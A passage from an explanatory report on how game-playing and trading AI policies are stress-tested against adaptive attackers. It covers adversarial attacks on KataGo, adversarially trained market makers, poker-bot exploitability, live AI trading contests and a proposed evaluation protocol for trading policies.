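| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had received little training. Retraining the attacker against it still took less computing than training the transformer.

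Attackers did become nearly useless against defenders that had trained against them, and looking further ahead helped the defenders more than before. The new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender, but only 4 per cent when that defender examined 4,096 positions per move. The original KataGo had lost 97 per cent of its games at that setting. A rival with a fixed strategy or a small budget would probably have given up.

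The main question is whether more rounds would eventually exhaust the attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any one attack takes little computing. But nearly all the successful attacks were variations on capturing a ring. A human who understands one can easily stop the others, whereas the networks seem to have learned particular sizes and shapes of ring without the general idea. KataGo also showed little sign of getting harder to attack. Retraining the attacker for the May 2024 version took 293 days of computing on a standard graphics chip, compared with 1,098 for the December 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues attribute some of the difference to luck and a slower training schedule.

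Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds. Searches that needed less computing would let a defender face many more attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, called MADRID, which trains no opponent and looks for situations that an agent handles badly. Variety matters too, because defences can have different weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 versions of one attack method on six defended agents, and the most damaging versions mostly differed from agent to agent.

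Training against attackers made the nine-round defender weaker in ordinary play. The original, undefended KataGo won 66 per cent of games against it when both examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength when they chose how much to train against attackers. The loss need not be permanent, because a perfect Go player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computing, but this was because of its architecture, not training against attackers.

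### Market makers trained against an adversary

The best-known experiment of this kind in trading is in Spooner and Savani's *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their market maker is a program that continually offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. It earns the difference when both offers are accepted, but between the two trades it holds shares whose price may move against it.

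Market-making programs usually train in a simulated market with fixed settings. Spooner and Savani let a second learning program choose, within limits, settings such as which way the price tends to drift and how readily other traders accept the market maker's offers. The second program gains whatever the market maker loses, so it stands in for traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense.

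Training against the adversary gives the market maker a reason to keep its position small. Suppose the adversary can make the price drift by up to 0.02 per period in either direction. If the market maker holds 100 shares, the adversary pushes the price down, for an expected loss of 2 per period. If it has sold 100 shares that it does not own, the adversary pushes the price up, and the expected loss is again 2. The expected loss is always 0.02 times the size of the position. In an ordinary simulation without drift, a large position costs nothing on average, so designers often have to add a penalty by hand to discourage it.

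Spooner and Savani found that their market makers became cautious without any such penalty. They also did better than conventionally trained ones on standard measures, whether or not the adversary was present in the test. Unlike in Go, training against an adversary did not measurably reduce ordinary performance. One likely reason is that conventional training had left the market maker taking risks that hurt it even without an adversary.

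The result is encouraging, but the adversary could only change a few settings of a known model. It could not place fake orders or learn the market maker's habits over several months. This training protects a market maker against bad conditions within the limits its designer chose, but a real opponent may find a weakness outside those limits.

An adversary trained only to do harm can also be unrealistic. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversary reduced every agent's score to zero by refusing to collect coins, which revealed nothing about the agents' weaknesses. The paper's method requires the adversary to act in a way that would make sense for a player pursuing its own reward with some partner. Rival trading firms also have to make money, so a market maker trained only against saboteurs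 may turn down profitable business to avoid attacks that no rival could afford to carry out.

More recent work trains several traders together. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trained a market maker alongside a program that carries out large orders, using a year of recorded market data with about 400 million orders. Both programs did better than standard benchmarks. They could adapt to each other, but the traders in the recorded data could not react to either. Each program also learned against only one partner, so the experiment shares the main weakness of self-play and gives little evidence of how either program would fare against a newly trained attacker.

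### What each method can promise

The methods differ mainly in how much they rely on having met the right opponents in advance.

| Method | What it relies on | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | A two-player zero-sum game that someone has solved | At least the value of the game on average |
| Restricted Nash response | A model of the opponent that is right with probability *q* | The highest gain against the model for its level of exploitability |
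| Li and Huang's checked responses | A game small enough to search completely | An expected loss per hand within the budget, even if the model is wrong |
| Safe exploitation | An opponent who makes outright mistakes, if it is to earn anything extra | At least the value of the game on average over the whole match |
| Fictitious play and response oracles | Finding the best reply at each step | An approach to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games |
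| Self-play | Opponents who play like the learner | Nothing in general |
| League and adversarial training | Training opponents that find the weaknesses later opponents will use | Nothing against a new attacker |

The guarantees in the first five rows depend on the game having two players with exactly opposed interests. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that every equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees the player the same value whatever the opponent does. This is because the opponent can hurt the player only by doing better herself, and in equilibrium she can't do better by changing her strategy.

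This can fail with as few as three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that person receives 1 from each. If all three match, nobody pays. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then earns 0 on average. Now suppose one player always plays heads and another always plays tails. The third player always matches one of them, so she loses 1 every round whatever she chooses. If she chooses at random, the other two gain 0.5 each on average and have no reason to change, so this is also an equilibrium. She plays the same strategy in both equilibria, and whether she earns 0 on average or loses 1 every round depends on the other two.

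A similar problem can arise between two players whose interests partly coincide. When two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, keeping left is an equilibrium strategy, and so is keeping right. But playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a driver who keeps left from a collision if the other keeps right.

A share market has many participants, and some trade for reasons other than profit, so a fund cannot count on equilibrium play to limit its losses. Unlike the third player, however, it can decline to trade, which earns 0 whatever the others do, not counting the money already spent on research. A fund can therefore limit its exposure by capping the size of its positions, even when it cannot work out how its rivals would exploit its policy.

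## Evaluating a policy against opponents that adapt

A cap on position size limits a fund's losses, but the fund still needs to estimate how much a policy will earn and how much it could lose to a rival. Most funds begin with a backtest, which runs the policy on past market data that its own trades did not affect.

### What the recorded market leaves out

Suppose a policy finds shares that are underpriced by 10 and buys 400 of them each time. If every order fills at the recorded price, the backtest shows a profit of 4,000. But if each share bought raises the price by 0.005, as in the earlier examples, the policy's own order adds 2 to the price and the profit is 3,200. Other firms may run the same policy, perhaps because they bought it from the same supplier. The table shows the results when all their orders fill together.

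| Firms running the policy | Rise in price | Profit per firm | Profit in the backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 12 | −800 | 4,000 |

These firms do worse than the competing traders in Kyle's model, who order less when they expect rivals. A fixed policy keeps buying 400 shares even when that loses money.

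A fund can estimate price impact from its own past orders, and it can simulate copies of a policy by repeating the policy's orders. Simulating rivals who respond to the policy is harder, because the historical data only covers what they did without it. Measures such as policy regret depend on what those rivals would have done if the policy had been running.

### Signals that nobody else was trading

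*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) aims to find trading signals that resist decay. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis about the market, another turns it into formulas based on prices and trading volumes, and a third backtests the formulas and reports back. The system penalises formulas that are complicated, don't match the hypothesis, or resemble known signals. To measure resemblance, it writes each formula as a tree of operations and finds the largest branch that the formula shares with any formula in a library of existing signals.

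The idea is sensible, because a signal unlike the well-known ones should have fewer rivals. But the system compares how formulas are written, and formulas that look different can still pick the same shares. For example, one might divide the closing price by the opening price, and another might subtract the logarithm of the opening price from the logarithm of the closing price. Both rank every share in the same order, even though their trees have almost nothing in common.

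Tang and colleagues tested the system on Chinese and US shares from 2021 to 2024. After fees, its portfolios beat the market index by 11.0 per cent a year in China and 8.7 per cent in the US. The fees were a fixed percentage of each trade, so in the test a large order cost no more per share than a small one.

To study decay, Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual returns in each of five years of Chinese data. The correlation stayed at about 0.02 for 15 of AlphaAgent's signals. It started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to about zero for a popular library of signals, the technical indicator RSI, and formulas from an older search method. They conclude that AlphaAgent's signals avoid the crowding that weakens traditional ones.

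The comparison can't support that conclusion. Traders already knew about RSI, so RSI's record includes any crowding they caused. Nobody could have copied AlphaAgent's signals during those years, because Tang and colleagues had not yet generated them. Some fund may have found similar patterns independently, but the test can't show whether any did. If nobody else used the signals, they would have kept their predictive power whether or not they could survive crowding.

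The result does count against two other explanations for decay, that the signals fitted accidents of the training data and that they depended on conditions that had since changed. Either kind of signal would probably have failed sooner. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the test period covers only four years. At least one of the five years probably came from the data used to develop the system.

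Such gaps are common. Xia and colleagues found that only 50 of the 80 studies in their survey of AI trading reported splitting their data in time order. In their guidelines, they ask researchers to allow for price impact but treat tests with several agents as optional for a complete trading system. Researchers could therefore follow every essential guideline without testing their program against an opponent that reacts.

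### Winning matches and resisting attack

Game-playing programs are easier to test against live opponents. Developers usually enter them in a tournament and rank them by results. But the other entrants may not be trying to exploit a given program, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well it would do against an opponent who had studied it.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured the difference for programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has far too many situations for anyone to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple attacker with access to each program's strategy. From the program's actions so far, the attacker works out how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then compares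 its options on the assumption that the program will either fold immediately or stay in without any further betting. If the attacker has nothing to pay to stay in the hand, the value of betting an amount *a* is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

Here *f* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 100, the bet is 100, *f* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.45. The bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55), or 61. Checking is worth 55 if the attacker would win 55 per cent of the time without betting, so the attacker bets.

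The table shows the attacker's best result against each program, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 per hand, because she alternates between losing 1,000 and 500.

| Program | Loss per hand to the attacker | Multiple of the loss from always folding |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 | 6.7 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 | 6.4 |
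| Slumbot | 4,020 | 5.4 |
| Act1 | 3,302 | 4.4 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margins between the top three programs were all under 24. Slumbot beat Act1 head-to-head but lost more to the attacker, so ranking the two by match results gives the opposite order from ranking them by measured losses to the attacker.

Folding every hand is still a worse strategy in practice, because it loses to everyone, while these programs do well against most opponents. The attacker also had information that a real rival would have to work out from play. But the losses show that a good tournament record is little evidence of how a program will do against its worst-case opponent.

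Most of the losses came from a shortcut the programs use to make the game manageable, which is to group similar hands and play them the same way. The top three programs in 2016 all used the same general approach, which may be why their matches against one another did not expose the weakness. A trading contest between similar AI systems could miss a shared flaw for the same reason.

### What a failed attack proves

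Lisý and Bowling's attacker uses rules specific to poker. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues replaced it with one that learns and can attack policies in many two-player games. They froze the policy under test and trained the attacker against it, combining reinforcement learning with a search over future moves.

They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Against a policy also trained by reinforcement learning, the attacker found 93 per cent of the true exploitability. That policy was slightly more exploitable than choosing actions at random. Its match results made it look less exploitable, because a near-equilibrium program won only about 30 per cent of what a best-responding opponent could have won from it.

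The attacker's result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. If the attacker wins 3 per hand, the policy's exploitability is at least 3. If it wins nothing, the policy may be sound or the attacker may be weak.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. An attacker limited to those sizes lost 536 a hand to it, but won 2,403 a hand when it could choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds of betting. Testing with only the limited attacker, a poor one, would have made the program seem very hard to beat.

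Giving an attacker more freedom can also make it less effective. Against Hyperborean 2013, the attacker won 5,062 a hand when it could bet only in the last two rounds. It won only 619 when it could bet from the start, because it bet heavily before it had learned enough about the program's cards.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat an early version of a program they had trained, but not later versions. They think it never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. Yet even the fully trained program could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, above its fifth difficulty level, so stronger opponents evidently existed and the attacker's training had failed to produce one.

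Different attackers also miss different weaknesses. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, the poker-specific attacker won 65 per cent of the maximum possible amount from a player who acted at random, while the trained attacker won 99 per cent. Against a player who always called, the poker-specific attacker won 99 per cent and the trained one 69 per cent. An evaluator who used only one attacker would have underestimated one player's potential losses by about a third.

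In games such as chess, exploitability alone can be a crude measure. A program that resigns on its first move is maximally exploitable, but so is an excellent program with one losing line of play that an opponent can always force. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. In Go, their attacker took much longer to learn to beat a program that examined more positions per move. The attacker won through a quirk of computer scoring, which counts dead stones that human players would remove, so the result reflects the training environment more than the program's skill at Go.

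Designers can also use trained attackers to improve a policy. *ApproxED* (2023) describes two methods that train policies to reduce how much learned best responses can gain against them. In games where players choose actions from a continuous range, the methods did better than earlier ones, which often cycled through strategies without settling. But this training uses the attackers' winnings as a proxy for how exploitable the policy is, so the policy may learn to resist only those attackers. An evaluation therefore needs attackers that were not used in training.

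### Contests with real money

A live contest prevents an AI model from profiting from memorized outcomes, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The best-known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported its results in May 2026. Eight AI models traded US technology shares in four two-week contests, each starting every contest with $10,000. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money.

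Two weeks is too short to identify a good strategy. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would still lose money in about 42 per cent of two-week periods, so one model's profit or loss means little. But 32 such strategies would produce about 18 profitable results on average, and the models produced six. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, although the results are not independent because the models traded the same shares at the same time.

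Frequent trading probably contributed. In the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of any model, while Qwen made 1,418 trades with the same instructions. Nof1's founder told Bloomberg that the models mistime trades, misjudge how much to stake and trade too often. These faults would lose money even if nobody was trying to exploit the models.

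The sums were also too small to test an edge at scale. An order for $10,000 is 0.001 per cent of a day's trading in a share with a turnover of $1 billion. It barely moves the price, and no large firm would bother to study whoever placed it. Even a steady profit would not have shown that a model could profit steadily with $100 million.

Public contests may also miss the successful systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows had yet shown a lasting edge. He also expects that people whose bots start to work will keep quiet about it, which would be sensible because disclosure can attract rivals.

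Another way to test models on future events is to score their forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which takes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. By October 2025 it had covered 1,367 events. It compares each model's forecast with the market price, a demanding standard because the price already reflects what many bettors know. If a contract that pays 1 costs 0.80 and its true chance of paying out is 0.90, a model that forecasts 0.90 has an edge of 0.10.

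Many of the models made well-calibrated forecasts and had promising returns, but Yang and colleagues found that they were slower than the market to take in new information as an event approached. These results are good evidence of forecasting skill but weaker evidence of future profit, because buying many contracts at 0.80 would push up the price, and other bettors could notice and follow.

The survey by Xia and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, lists several newer tests. One measures the gap between backtests and live results in crypto markets, and another, Foresight-9, evaluates adaptive trading agents on events that have not yet happened. But the survey notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of large numbers of AI traders on a market.

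### Simulated markets that react

A simulator can include the reactions that recorded data lacks, but it is usually less realistic. The recorded traders in JaxMARL-HFT cannot react to the policy being tested. The markets simulated by Spooner and Savani and by Dou and colleagues do react, but they are simplified models.

Xia and colleagues describe a newer simulator, FinEvo (2026), in which a population of trading strategies competes and evolves. A strategy's performance depends on which others are present, which a backtest cannot show. However, FinEvo settles trades by the rules of a market game, so a fund would need to check its results further before using them to predict profits on a real exchange. Xia and colleagues regard such simulators as exploratory and warn that they need careful calibration against real trading data. Without it, a policy may succeed by exploiting quirks of the simulator,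 much as the Go attacker exploited computer scoring.

A simulator could reproduce the typical size of price changes and still mispredict how rivals respond to a new policy. Published trading strategies offer one way to check. A researcher could reveal a signal to the simulated traders on a particular date and measure how far its returns fall. If the signal kept its full return, or lost it within a week, the simulator would not match the partial decline that McLean and Pontiff found. Passing this test would be evidence that the simulator models crowding correctly, but not that it correctly models a rival who targets one particular fund.

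### A test protocol

No single test covers all of these problems, but a developer can combine several, starting with the cheapest:

1. Test the policy on data from after the AI model's training cutoff, and after the last date that anyone used to choose or adjust the policy. This detects memorised outcomes and strategies that succeeded by luck. If there is too little new data, hiding names and dates can help to detect memory.
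2. Charge a price impact that grows with order size, and repeat the test at several sizes. This detects an edge that is too small for the amount the fund wants to invest. In the example at the start of this section, an order for 1,600 shares makes the same profit as one for 400.
3. Add copies of the policy, first with fixed orders and then with each copy retraining on recent results. This detects crowding, as well as the unstable predictions that can arise when similar funds retrain together. If the policy profits from other traders' mistakes, let simulated versions of those traders learn too, to test for correction.
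4. Freeze the policy and train several new attackers, using different methods and starting points. This detects counter-exploitation. Some attackers should have full access to the policy, and others only what a rival could observe. Starting them against weakened versions of the policy gives them some early wins to learn from.
5. After every change to the policy, retrain the old attackers and train new ones. This detects defences that stop only known attacks, as happened repeatedly in Go.
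6. Plot the largest loss that any attacker caused against the amount spent on training it. This detects a policy that seemed safe only because its attackers had too little training.

The third, fourth and fifth steps are only as reliable as the simulator, so a developer should repeat them with different assumptions about how other traders behave.

The plot also helps to show whether an attack would be worth a rival's money. Suppose a developer tests two policies and finds these losses:

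| Spent on training the attacker | Policy A's loss per trade | Policy B's loss per trade |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $0.50 |
| $100,000 | $1 | $0.75 |
| $1,000,000 | $30 | $0.75 |

At an attack budget of $10,000, the developer would prefer policy A. But if policy A's owner would take 50,000 trades to notice the losses and stop, an attacker could spend $1 million and collect $1.5 million. Against policy B, an attacker who spent $10,000 would collect $25,000. These figures assume that the attacker receives everything the policy loses, which may not happen in a market with many traders. They are also lower bounds, because a cleverer attacker might do the same damage for less.

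If each owner stopped after 10,000 trades instead, none of the attacks in the table would pay for itself. The most expensive attack on policy A would cost $1 million and bring in $300,000. But if four firms ran policy A, an attacker could use the same method against all of them and collect $1.2 million. Firms that run the same policy therefore compete for the same profit and also give a rival more reason to learn how to exploit it.
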